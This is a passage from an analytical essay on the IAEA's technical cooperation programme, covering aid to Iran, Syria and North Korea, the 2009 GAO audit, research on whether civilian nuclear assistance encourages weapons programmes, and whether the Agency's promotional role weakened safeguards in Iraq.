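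Iran learned to make both compounds anyway. In October 2003 it told the Agency for the first time that it had produced small quantities of them between 1981 and 1993, according to an IAEA report reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Iranian officials have often blamed their secrecy on Western refusals to supply technology. Those refusals may explain some of what Iran did later, but it began these experiments two years before the Agency turned it down.

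Nobody has shown that the Agency's assistance was used in the secret work, but nobody has published a thorough search for such a link either. Early in 2007 some members of the Board wanted an account of past projects in Iran, to find out whether Iran had abused them. But the report they received covered current projects, as Arms Control Wonk's *What's One TC Project Among Friends?* (2007) pointed out.

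### Bushehr and Arak

A German company began building two power reactors near Bushehr in the 1970s and stopped after the 1979 revolution. In 1995 Russia agreed to finish one of them for $800 million. The IAEA helped Iran evaluate bids, assess the half-built plant and train safety regulators. By May 1997 it had spent about $1.26 million on seven projects connected with Bushehr, according to GAO, and had budgeted roughly another $1 million up to 1999.

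The US government opposed any nuclear sale to Iran. A former CIA director told a Senate hearing in 1997 that running the reactor would give the Iranians expertise relevant to weapons. In 2007 the State Department reported to Congress on three Agency projects for operating and maintaining the plant. According to a second audit, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), the department concluded that the main exporting countries would refuse to transfer such technology to Iran directly. If so, Iran was getting technology through the Agency that the Agency's largest donors would not have sold it.

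However, much of the help concerned safety, and Bushehr, which began producing electricity in 2011, is a poor source of bomb material as long as Russia supplies its fuel and takes the used fuel back. The alleged link to weapons is the general experience Iranian engineers gained, and that link is hard to prove or rule out.

Governments worried more about Arak, where Iran was building a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor. Iran said the reactor would make medical isotopes, but one of this kind and size could also make roughly a bomb's worth of plutonium a year without enriched fuel. In 2006 Iran asked the Agency for help with the reactor in a proposal called "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". The Agency's staff approved the proposal for funding, although the Board had asked Iran that February to reconsider building the reactor.

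The United States and other members objected, and in November the Board declined to approve the project. Boureston and Lacey note in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* that the Board had denied or suspended requests before. An article archived by the Global Policy Forum says the Board suspended the project indefinitely, so the decision may not have been an outright refusal.

Iran had asked for safety advice, so the refusal meant that construction continued without it. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement Iran removed the reactor's core and filled it with concrete, and Israel bombed the site in June 2025. The reactor never ran, so it made no plutonium.

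### How Resolution 1737 cut Iran's projects

In December 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran for refusing to suspend enrichment. Paragraph 16 of its Resolution 1737 limited the IAEA's technical cooperation with Iran to food, agriculture, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes, along with work needed for light-water reactors such as Bushehr. It barred any cooperation related to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water.

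The Agency's staff then had to fit 55 existing projects into these categories. Fifteen were for Iran alone, and the rest were shared with other countries. The table shows how the staff sorted them in the IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007).

| Type of project | Could continue | Case by case | Stopped for Iran | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| National | 11 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
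| Regional | 20 | 10 | 4 | 34 |
| Interregional | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| All | 33 | 12 | 10 | 55 |

Of the three national projects that stopped, one would have prepared Iran to build more nuclear power stations, another would have helped it set up a nuclear technology centre, and the third used radiation to treat cables and wire. Iran also lost its place in several regional projects that taught planning and management, because the resolution made no exception for those subjects. Meanwhile, the Agency kept helping Iran start up Bushehr, which the staff classed as safety work. The staff judged projects by the Council's categories rather than by their military value, so the list is a poor guide to which ones might have helped a bomb programme.

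Western governments had wanted to cut many of the projects, but the bloc of developing countries to which Iran belongs resisted, according to Dawn's *IAEA suspends N-aid projects in Iran* (2007). The Board accepted the staff's list by consensus on 8 March 2007, DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007) reported. UN News' *In nuclear dispute with Iran UN atomic watchdog suspends 22 technical aid* (2007) described all 22 affected projects as suspended. This overstates the cuts because Iran could still take part in 12 of them if the staff cleared each activity. The European Union's *EU Statement on IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei's Report on Technical Cooperation* asked for full information on the help Iran received outside the TC programme as well.

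Iran received $1 million in technical cooperation that year. It was never likely to give up enrichment to keep the full amount, and it continued to enrich uranium.

### Iran since the sanctions returned

The limits lapsed in January 2016, when the 2015 agreement took effect. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in that agreement to bring back Resolution 1737 and the other UN sanctions. Iran, Russia and China say the restoration is invalid. Governments that accept it consider the Agency bound again by paragraph 16, which allows it to help an Iranian hospital or farm laboratory but not to revive the plan for a nuclear technology centre.

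The Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025, the day before Israel attacked. Iran restricted inspections after the strikes. There were further attacks in 2026, and Grossi was still asking Iran for access that year. The limits on inspection make the permitted assistance harder to supervise, because staff who approve a shipment as medical or agricultural need some way of knowing where it ends up.

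### Syria's power-plant study

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria in September 2007. The following April, the US government said it had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied this. It let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and then refused to let them return. Also in 2008, the IAEA's Board was considering a project to help Syria study whether a nuclear power plant was feasible.

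Several governments, including that of the United States, said that approving the study would be "wholly inappropriate" while Syria was withholding cooperation that inspectors needed. ElBaradei, then Director General, replied that it would be inappropriate to block the study before the Agency had verified the claims about the building. The Board approved the study in November. According to GAO, the United States did not try to stop the study after receiving assurances that the Agency would monitor it closely and that Syria would use any equipment only as intended.

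The study has no known connection with weapons work. It concerned a future power station, and the suspected reactor had already been destroyed. The critics had a stronger argument that Syria should not receive nuclear help while it obstructed an investigation, and later events supported them. In May 2011 the Agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Under ElBaradei's rule, a government keeps its assistance for as long as it can stall inspectors, and Syria stalled them for more than two years after the study was approved.

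### North Korea's uranium prospecting

From 1987 to 1994 the Agency spent about $396,000 on two projects that helped North Korea look for uranium. It supplied exploration equipment, a small computer and data-processing software. The stated aim was to assess the country's uranium for a future nuclear power programme.

North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which started up in 1986, runs on natural uranium and makes plutonium well suited to bombs, so more ore would have been useful to the weapons programme. But the country had uranium mines before the Agency's projects began, and GAO's account of the projects does not trace any uranium from the surveys to Yongbyon. Prospecting, like conversion, lies outside the four sensitive areas.

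The Agency was slow to stop assisting North Korea. The Board found the country in non-compliance in April 1993, after it refused inspectors access to two sites that they suspected held nuclear waste. The Director General, Hans Blix, assured US congressional representatives that assistance had ceased. But in April 1994 the American ambassador in Vienna wrote to him that several projects were still running or had only recently begun. On 10 June 1994 the Board suspended all assistance except medical help, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Agency three days later.

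This was a rare use of the Board's power to cut off assistance over a safeguards breach, and it came 14 months after the finding. It had little value as a threat because by then North Korea was defying inspectors over plutonium, and the later of the two uranium projects had a budget of only $87,000.

### The audit of 2009

The US auditors returned to the subject in 2009 at the request of a Senate subcommittee. They added up what the programme had paid between 1997 and 2007 to four countries that the US government listed as sponsors of terrorism, and to the three members outside the NPT.

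| Country | Assistance, 1997–2007 (US$ million) | Why the auditors listed it |
|---|---:|---|
| Pakistan | 17.3 | Outside the NPT |
| Iran | 15.6 | Listed as a sponsor of terrorism |
| Syria | 14.5 | Listed as a sponsor of terrorism |
| Cuba | 13.7 | Listed as a sponsor of terrorism |
| Sudan | 11.9 | Listed as a sponsor of terrorism |
| Israel | 3.9 | Outside the NPT |
| India | 3.4 | Outside the NPT |

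The four states listed as sponsors of terrorism received $55.7 million through 111 projects. Being on that list is weak evidence of nuclear risk. Nobody seriously suspected Sudan of building a bomb, and the United States objected to the Agency's work on Cuba's unfinished power station largely because of concerns about the station's safety.

Pakistan is a more awkward case because it tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and still received more than any other country in the table. The projects the auditors describe in Pakistan and Israel dealt with insect pests, nuclear medicine, radiation physics and safety. No link between the Agency's help and Pakistan's weapons is on record, but a technician trained by the Agency could move to a plant that inspectors never visit. Libya, which gave up a secret weapons programme in 2003, had received help with livestock, among other things, but it bought its centrifuges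 from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan.

The auditors' more serious finding was that outside reviewers knew very little about the projects. From 1998 to 2006, American nuclear laboratories checked 1,565 proposals for proliferation risks, but they had only the title for 97 per cent of them. The Arak proposal shows how little a title may reveal. The laboratories had some concern about 43 proposals, and the Agency approved at least 34 of these. The State Department could document its response to only one, Arak.

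An appendix to the audit makes the gap look worse. The laboratories raised concerns about 23 of the 1,519 proposals they judged by title (1.5 per cent), but about 20 of the 46 on which they had further details (43 per cent). Reviewers probably looked hardest for details on proposals that already worried them, so the true rate across all proposals must be far below 43 per cent. A concern could also be slight, and the laboratories rated only one proposal as high risk. Still, some risky projects may have passed because nobody outside the Agency had read more than a line about them.

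The Agency's Department of Safeguards has run its own check on TC projects since 2004. It would not tell GAO how many proposals had raised concerns, because the Agency treats project information as confidential between itself and the recipient, so GAO could not judge whether the check worked. GAO also found that the Agency did not systematically track what its former trainees went on to do.

### What the auditors wanted and what they got

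GAO made ten recommendations to the State Department, including getting details of proposals earlier, seeing the results of the Agency's internal checks and keeping track of former trainees. Others were about money and management, such as ending assistance to rich countries. GAO also suggested that Congress consider withholding the American share of Technical Cooperation Fund spending in countries listed as sponsors of terrorism, as the United States already did for Cuba.

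The State Department agreed with seven of the recommendations, took no position on three and strongly opposed the suggestion to Congress. It argued that members' contributions go into a common pool, so holding back money would shrink the whole programme without stopping any project in Iran. It also expected that developing countries would resent the cut and that the United States would find it harder to win support in the Board for investigating Iran and Syria. The Department added that nobody had shown that any Agency project in these countries had contributed to weapons of mass destruction.

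The auditors replied that a lack of evidence was not proof, particularly when reviewers had seen so little. They were right, but the State Department had the stronger argument about money. Withholding it would have expressed disapproval and done some diplomatic harm without revealing anything more about the projects.

The IAEA offered only technical comments on the audit in 2009. In 2011 Gene Aloise, the GAO director responsible for the audit, told a committee of Congress that IAEA officials supported some of the recommendations but said several would need decisions by the member states (Aloise 2011, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*). By then, members received descriptions of proposals five weeks before the Board's decision instead of two. An official at the US Department of Energy told the auditors that the extra time helped, but the descriptions were not much more informative than before.

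GAO eventually counted eight of the ten recommendations as implemented, but its standard was generous. For example, it counted the recommendation to track trainees, although the online system for doing so is voluntary for them. In 2011, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to withhold the money, but neither bill became law.

### Why it is hard to say no

The IAEA's staff believe they have no authority to refuse a country assistance. The Statute bars political conditions incompatible with its terms, and the head of the technical cooperation programme told the auditors that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it. Each year the State Department asked the Agency to consider, when allocating funds, whether a recipient had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The staff said they could not do so unless the member states adopted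 such a rule. Seventeen states and territories without a comprehensive agreement in force received $6.7 million in 2007. Thirteen of them were NPT parties that had missed the treaty's deadline for concluding one.

The members could adopt such a rule, but many of them receive projects themselves. The Board prefers to act by consensus, and it receives the projects as one long list. American officials told GAO in 1997 that members considered the projects approved by the time the list reached the Board, and that formal objections would be rare. A government that objects risks a quarrel with the developing-country bloc, which may then hold up something the objector wants more.

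A third difficulty is deciding how much evidence should be required to stop assistance. In 2008 the case against Syria rested largely on American intelligence and on what inspectors had found in a single visit. If accusations alone were enough, any government with an intelligence service could try to cut off its enemies. A formal finding of non-compliance is a safer test because it follows an inspection and a decision by the Board. But the Board made such a finding against Iran in September 2005, and the Agency restricted no projects until February 2007, after the Security Council had ordered it to. The Council's order made agreement easier because members could accept the cuts as a legal duty without conceding that the Board should judge who deserves help.

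These obstacles are partly political, because members have acted quickly when enough of them wanted to. They did so against Israel in 1981, although nobody had found it in breach of a safeguards agreement.

The Arak decision suggests a more workable approach: refuse a single project and leave the country's other assistance alone. The Board only had to agree that the Agency should not assist this reactor. It did not have to declare Iran a violator again or stop its cancer and livestock projects. The approach depends on members understanding what they are voting on, and it works best before assistance is delivered, because the Agency cannot take back training.

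## Does peaceful nuclear assistance make weapons programmes more likely?

Political scientists' answers depend on the kind of assistance. Foreign help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design has made it easier to acquire nuclear weapons. The evidence on milder forms of aid is disputed, and nuclear power stations seem to add little or no risk. These findings come from comparing many countries over several decades, because no single country's record can answer the question. Nobody knows what Iran or Pakistan would have done without help.

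### How help could lead to a bomb, or away from one

Engineers who learn to run a reactor gain some of the skills a weapons programme needs, and the reactor makes plutonium. A government that already has both can start a weapons programme more cheaply, so it may do so in response to a threat that would not have justified starting from nothing. A civilian programme also gives it an excuse to buy sensitive equipment. It can say that it wants an enrichment plant to make reactor fuel, and cite Article IV of the NPT. Assistance may also build up a nuclear bureaucracy that later lobbies for weapons to gain money and prestige.

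Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civilian programmes also create obstacles to weapons programmes. Foreign contracts, inspections and visible sites give intelligence agencies more to watch, and a country with nuclear power stations has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their nuclear programme, most said that Taiwan must accept them, because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear plants and the United States controlled the fuel.

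The nuclear bureaucracy can also be an obstacle to a weapons programme. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, Japanese nuclear industry officials opposed even considering a Japanese bomb because it might disrupt their reprocessing plans.

Hymans (2011) goes further and argues from the case of Yugoslavia that civil nuclear cooperation can hold back a developing country's capacity to build weapons. One case shows that this is possible, but not that it is common.

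### Help with the most sensitive technology

The clearest evidence concerns the most dangerous help. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, counted a country as receiving "sensitive nuclear assistance" if another state did any of the following:

- helped it design or build nuclear weapons
- gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material
- helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material.

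He required at least two sources for each case. His data cover all countries from 1945 to 2000, and he allowed for other influences such as wealth and industrial capacity. Countries that had received sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Of the nine countries that acquired them in this period, China had received sensitive assistance from the Soviet Union, Israel from France, and Pakistan from China.

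Israel's programme shows how the help worked. In 1958 Israel had little more than an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained its scientists and gave it a weapon design. Israel had assembled its first bomb by 1967. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for sensitive help, but both refused, and Egypt never built a weapon.

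However, much of the assistance Kroenig counts was deliberate help with a bomb, so it provides little evidence about peaceful assistance. Most IAEA projects fall far outside his definition. It also excludes research and power reactors, and so leaves out the Canadian-supplied reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test.

### Is ordinary cooperation risky too?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, looked at a much wider range of help, using more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in getting the bomb, and that the link was stronger for countries facing security threats. He concluded that even training scientists or supplying a power reactor raises the risk, and that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".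 In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), he separated the agreements by type and found the same link for those concerning nuclear power.

But a signed agreement does not show that a country received any help. Miller points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. For these countries, the agreements may reflect their governments' interest in nuclear technology more than any help they received.

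Four critics, including Kroenig, replied to Fuhrmann's article, and *International Security* printed their replies with his answer in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Correspondence*. In his own work, Kroenig left out scientific exchanges and reactors because he considered them less relevant to building weapons, while Fuhrmann says that they also raise the risk. If Fuhrmann is right, export controls limited to enrichment and reprocessing don't cover all the assistance that raises the risk.

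*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studied the IAEA's own assistance, using data on its technical cooperation (TC) programme. It found that since 1972, countries receiving TC on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes the ways to make bomb material, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

This finding applies to only a small part of the programme and gives no reason to suspect a radiotherapy centre or a sterile-fly project. It also concerns governments' decisions to seek weapons and does not show that the Agency's help made any weapons programme succeed.

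### What happened in countries with nuclear power

Miller tested whether power reactors lead to weapons programmes. Twenty-eight countries had a power reactor running or under construction at some time between 1945 and 2009 but never pursued nuclear weapons. Seventeen countries pursued them after 1954, when the first power reactor was connected to a grid. Only five of these had begun a nuclear energy programme first: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan.

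He then compared how likely countries with and without power reactors were to start a weapons programme. Each observation is a country-year, meaning one country in one year. The table gives his results for 1954–2000, with the number of programme starts calculated from his percentages.

| Countries compared | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No reactor running or being built | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
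| Reactor running or being built | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No reactor running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Reactor running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |

Countries with nuclear reactors seem more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if reactors under construction are counted, but slightly less likely if only operating reactors are. Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a weapons programme more feasible. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, most of which allowed for such differences. Nuclear power had no clear effect in any of them, though in seven the estimated effect was a lower risk.

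Miller's results are evidence against the old belief that power reactors greatly increase the risk, but they do not prove that the effect is zero. As he acknowledges, a study could easily miss a moderate effect because there have been so few weapons programmes.

### From a relative risk to an actual one

In the first comparison, a power programme multiplies the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme by about two and a half. That sounds alarming, but the starting chance is only 0.20 per cent. To find the chance over 20 years, assume that it stays the same each year and work out how likely a country is to go all 20 years without starting a programme:

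Without nuclear power: 1 − 0.9980²⁰ = 3.9%

With nuclear power: 1 − 0.9949²⁰ = 9.7%

Much of this gap probably reflects wealth and industry. Once Miller allowed for them, the odds of starting a weapons programme were only 1.4 times as high with nuclear power, and even that difference could easily be due to chance. For rare events the odds and the probability are almost the same, so the yearly chance rises from 0.20 to about 0.28 per cent:

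With nuclear power, after the adjustment: 1 − 0.9972²⁰ = 5.5%

If 100 similar countries had no nuclear power, about four would start a weapons programme within 20 years; if they all had it, five or six would. One more nuclear-armed state could still matter a great deal, so even a small probability may be unacceptable. But most countries with power reactors would never try to build a bomb.

### Few cases and disputed dates

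The calculation rests on four weapons programmes in countries with reactors, so one doubtful case can change the result. Work on Iran's Bushehr reactor had stopped by the time Iran started its weapons programme during the war with Iraq. Without Iran, the apparent link in Miller's simplest model becomes much weaker. Argentina is the only country in his data with a power reactor already running when its weapons programme began, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Pakistan's first power reactor started running 11 months after its weapons programme began.

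The classification of North Korea also affects the comparison of how often countries succeed in acquiring nuclear weapons. Miller classes it as having no energy programme when it acquired them. On that basis, four of the nine countries that pursued weapons alongside nuclear power acquired them (44 per cent), against three of the eight that pursued them without it (38 per cent). If North Korea moves to the other group, the rates become 50 and 29 per cent. In two other lists of weapons programmes, by different researchers, countries with nuclear power have no clear advantage whichever group North Korea is in.

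A small number of cases also makes chance findings more likely. According to Miller, researchers had reported more than 30 supposedly significant predictors of nuclear proliferation. With so few weapons programmes to explain, some of these must be coincidences.

### Did the help create the ambition?

A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for nuclear assistance, so assistance can precede the official start of a weapons programme without causing it. Researchers try to avoid this problem by measuring assistance a year or so before the programme starts, but a government may have been considering a bomb for much longer. Sweden set up its civilian programme in the late 1940s partly to lay the foundation for nuclear weapons. It later found that relying on American technology made a bomb harder to build, and it never fully pursued one.

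Suppliers' choices about whom to help can also mislead researchers. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that states sign civilian nuclear agreements mainly for strategic reasons, and found little sign that concern about proliferation guides them. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, likewise found that the supplier's strategic position best explains who provides sensitive help, and that states are more likely to give it to a country with which they share an enemy. But a country with a dangerous enemy may want the bomb even without that help. Statistical models can account for known rivalries and past conflicts, but not for secret intentions.

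The IAEA's assistance avoids part of this problem, because every member may apply and no single supplier picks the recipients. But governments choose what to ask for, so a request for fuel-cycle help may be a sign of interest in weapons. Brown and Kaplow's finding could therefore reflect that existing interest as well as the effect of the aid. Iran's secret uranium work, for example, came before the proposed help with conversion.

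Selection could also make nuclear power look safer than it is, if suppliers refused reactors to the countries they distrusted most. Miller found little evidence of this. Other governments tried to stop Libya and Iran from building power reactors but succeeded only with Libya, which already had a weapons programme.

### Do inspections and sanctions explain the difference?

To see whether power programmes attract attention, Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries seeking weapons. The assessments underestimated progress 15 per cent of the time when the country had a power reactor running or under construction, and 52 per cent of the time when it had none.

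This supports his argument less than it seems to. Analysts overestimated 48 per cent of the programmes with reactors, compared with 15 per cent of the others. They were correct about 37 per cent of those with reactors and 33 per cent of those without. Reactors apparently made analysts more suspicious but hardly more accurate. Suspicion can still lead governments to act early, but it can also lead them to act against a threat that is smaller than they think. The declassified papers also may not be typical.

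The evidence on sanctions is clearer. Countries seeking weapons that had a nuclear energy programme were under American nonproliferation sanctions in 29 per cent of years, compared with 9 per cent for those without one. But sanctions restrain a country only if other governments are willing to use them. The United States imposed none on France, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. All three acquired nuclear weapons while running civilian power programmes, as did South Africa.

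A country that decides against nuclear weapons can still be close to having them. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and that 15 of these had nuclear power programmes. He considers this much less dangerous than an actual arsenal, and some of these countries might have built one if they had not faced outside pressure. But if a country that could make bomb material quickly decided to build a weapon, others would have less time to respond.

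### Why a small project may carry more risk than a power station

The results for power reactors and for IAEA assistance may both be right. Miller suggests that the political restraints work better on a power programme because it is large, visible and expensive to lose. A country loses much less when IAEA aid ends, so a fuel-cycle project can provide useful knowledge without making the recipient dependent enough to fear losing the aid. Iran, for example, kept enriching uranium after the Agency cut its projects there in 2007.

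This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. Kroenig's finding on sensitive assistance is the best supported, because the case histories show what the recipients gained. Brown and Kaplow's result is a good reason to examine fuel-cycle requests closely, even if weapons ambitions explain part of it. Fuhrmann's claim that almost any civilian cooperation spreads nuclear weapons is harder to defend, given the countries that signed agreements without building weapons and the weak results for reactors.

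Refusing a country a nuclear power station would not keep it from building a bomb. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued uranium enrichment largely in secret and without a nuclear power programme. By the 1991 Gulf War, it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. American analysts had underestimated the danger partly because they expected Iraq to need a large foreign-supplied reactor first.

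## Did the promotional role weaken safeguards?

Iraq was able to hide its enrichment programme from inspectors who visited the country regularly, mainly because governments had kept the inspectors' powers narrow and told them little about secret sites. Some governments did so to protect their own nuclear industries, a motive they would have had even if the IAEA had never run an aid programme. The evidence from Iraq therefore gives only limited support to the many critics who blamed the Agency's dual mandate.

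### How promotion might weaken inspection

The charge is usually made in general terms. The anti-nuclear campaigner Linda Pentz Gunter wrote in CounterPunch's *The IAEA Cannot Both Police Proliferation and Promote Nuclear Power* that the Agency cannot be "both nuclear policeman and promoter". An expert quoted by the environmental group Bellona (2009) likewise held that the two mandates undermine each other. Neither statement can be tested without saying how promotion does the damage. There are four main possibilities:

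- Assistance may compete with inspection for money, because developing countries accept a larger safeguards budget only if aid grows too.
- Staff who help a country build up its nuclear programme may be reluctant to accuse it of cheating.
- The Board may be lenient with suspects, because many of its members receive assistance and others export reactors.
- An agency that regards nuclear energy as a benefit may tolerate enrichment and reprocessing plants that it cannot inspect well enough.

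Several American critics have focused on the tolerance of sensitive nuclear plants. Paul Leventhal, founder of the Nuclear Control Institute, campaigned against the civilian use of plutonium partly because he doubted that inspectors could detect a theft in time. Victor Gilinsky, a former US nuclear regulator, and Henry Sokolski argue that the NPT gives no automatic right to plants that inspectors cannot safeguard effectively.

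Their technical point is sound. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If inspectors can measure it only to within 1 per cent, as much as 80 kilograms could go missing without showing clearly in the accounts, which is ten times the amount the IAEA considers roughly enough for a bomb. Cameras and seals reduce the risk but do not make the measurements more accurate.

### Richter's warning about Osirak

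Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Twelve days after the bombing, Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, told a Senate committee that inspections could not have stopped Iraq from making plutonium there.

Richter's testimony, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), explains how Iraq might have made plutonium for bombs. Operators would place natural uranium in or around the reactor core, then separate out the plutonium in shielded rooms supplied by Italy. Richter thought the reactor could make 17 to 24 kilograms a year, enough for two or three bombs. Iraq had already bought 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake, which was exempt from inspection until it was processed further.

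An inspector would probably have missed all this. He could check only the material that Iraq or its supplier had declared, which meant counting fuel elements and looking for the blue glow of a working core. He would visit about three times a year, with several weeks' notice, and Iraq could remove the extra uranium within days. Iraq could also refuse inspectors by nationality. Only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had gone there since 1976, so Richter was describing inspections he had not carried out.

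Richter blamed the "narrowly focused rights to conduct inspections" that member states had granted, not the Agency's promotional role, and he called the Agency very necessary. He made the same case that October in *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, which urged governments to remove some of the constraints. But part of his testimony fits the complaint about staff culture. He said an inspector would agree to postpone a visit to avoid friction, and had to prepare himself mentally "to ignore the many signs" of secret work. Richter attributed this timidity to the rules and to each inspector's awareness of his own country's relations with Iraq.

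Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated?* reports that the Agency's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, insisted that inspectors or French technicians would detect cheating "with very high probability". The US administration also disputed Richter's account, in comments it checked with the IAEA, pointing out that Iraq could not make so much plutonium without frequent deliveries of French fuel. The safeguards agreement allowed up to 50 inspector-days a year at each of the two French reactors, and the Agency planned further checks once Osirak started up. Osirak never ran, so nobody can know whether those checks would have worked.

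One part of the administration's reply looks bad in hindsight. The administration said that inspectors could not reasonably "roam across a country looking for unreported nuclear materials", and that safeguards should not depend on searching for suspected activities. Richter had warned the State Department about Iraq's intentions the year before, according to JTA's *Likelihood Emerges State Dept. May Never Report on Review of U.S. Arms*.

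### What the inspectors missed

Two inspectors returned to the bombed site in November 1981. The IAEA reported that they accounted for all 12.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in the French fuel and found no evidence of a breach. Their finding was correct but covered only declared material. Iraq's secret weapons programme apparently began that year.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the Agency far wider powers in Iraq than it had elsewhere. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, and other governments told them where to look. By the end of October they had found that Iraq was secretly pursuing three methods of enriching uranium. One used large electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. Fischer cites estimates that the whole programme would have cost an industrialised country more than ten billion dollars. Gary Milhollin,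 who ran an American research group on proliferation, told Congress in *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) that without the invasion of Kuwait, Saddam Hussein would very likely have been assembling his first bomb by then.

The safeguarded reactor fuel was still in place, so the routine inspections had done the narrow job governments had given them. But some of the secret research took place at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre that inspectors had been visiting for years, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and that the inspectors did not ask to enter.

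Iraq was meanwhile a member in good standing. In September 1981 it led an attempt to suspend Israel from the Agency, which the United States and other Western countries defeated after weeks of lobbying, according to *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), a paper by the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. Iraq was sitting on the Board when the Board condemned it in July 1991. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected in the 1990s, later wrote that Iraq had used its positions in the Agency to learn how inspections worked and how to evade them. Former colleagues have disputed much of what Hamza said about his own importance, but a seat on the Board would certainly have helped Iraq learn about inspections.

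Iraq also received technical assistance, according to the American auditors' 1997 review. Public accounts indicate that the weapons programme got its equipment mostly from Iraqi workshops and foreign companies. Training is harder to trace, so the Agency may have taught some of the programme's scientists without much affecting the result.

### Was promotion to blame?

Competition for money had some effect on safeguards. Hans Blix, Eklund's successor, told the Senate committee in 1991 that the Agency had about 200 inspectors for almost 1,000 installations (*Statement by IAEA Director General Hans Blix on IAEA Inspections in Iraq*). He thought that more frequent visits might have discouraged Iraq. Developing countries' demand for balance made the safeguards budget harder to increase, and Hibbs reports that some of those involved saw the deal as a "cynical compromise". But his figures also show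 that the safeguards budget grew roughly eightfold between 1970 and 1994, while the Technical Cooperation Fund grew about tenfold. Blix blamed seven years of zero real growth, a policy that the main contributors applied to international organisations generally. More money would have paid for more visits to declared sites, but Iraq was enriching uranium elsewhere.

The suspicion that staff would not accuse a client is harder to test, because nobody can see the questions inspectors chose not to ask. North Korea is the best comparison. In 1992 the Agency's analysis of samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Early the next year Blix demanded access to two undeclared sites, and the Board supported him after seeing American satellite photographs. At the time, the Agency was still helping North Korea prospect for uranium. North Korean officials complained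 that inspectors were behaving like policemen searching a suspect's house. The Agency had become much more assertive within two years while keeping both jobs, so the dual mandate alone cannot explain its earlier passivity.

The Board was not lenient once the evidence was public. Seventeen members sponsored the July 1991 resolution against Iraq, and only Iraq voted against it. But this was an easy case, because Iraq had just lost a war to a coalition that included several of the sponsors.

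The influence of exporting countries mattered more than the Agency's promotional role, and it began earlier. When governments negotiated the standard NPT safeguards agreement in 1970, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries wanted to protect commercial secrets and keep down the cost of inspection, so routine inspectors could visit only agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. Blix told the Senate that the system reflected the industrial states' reluctance to give inspectors far-reaching rights. France and Italy then sold Iraq the equipment that worried Richter, who feared that the Agency would become a scapegoat for the exporters. An interest in nuclear trade did weaken safeguards here, but through national governments. A separate inspection agency would have had the same members and probably much the same rules.

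Tolerating sensitive plants contributed little to Iraq's success, because Iraq hid its enrichment equipment instead of declaring it. The problem is real in countries that enrich openly, such as Iran, but governments claim the right to enrich under Article IV of the NPT. Removing promotion from the IAEA's Statute would not change that article.

The law was only part of the problem. The standard agreement already allowed "special inspections" beyond the usual places, and if a state refused, the Board could order it to admit inspectors. Before 1991 the Agency had never used this power to visit an undeclared site. Blix said this was because it had never had information pointing to one. Governments had kept their satellite pictures and other intelligence to themselves for fear of exposing their sources. Without that intelligence, the Agency had good reason not to demand entry to an unknown factory,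 but less reason to ignore unexplained buildings at Tuwaitha.

### The reforms of the 1990s

In July 1991 Blix told the Board that finding secret work depended on intelligence about suspect sites, an unquestioned right to visit them at short notice, and support from the Security Council when a state refused. The reforms of the next six years dealt mainly with information and access.

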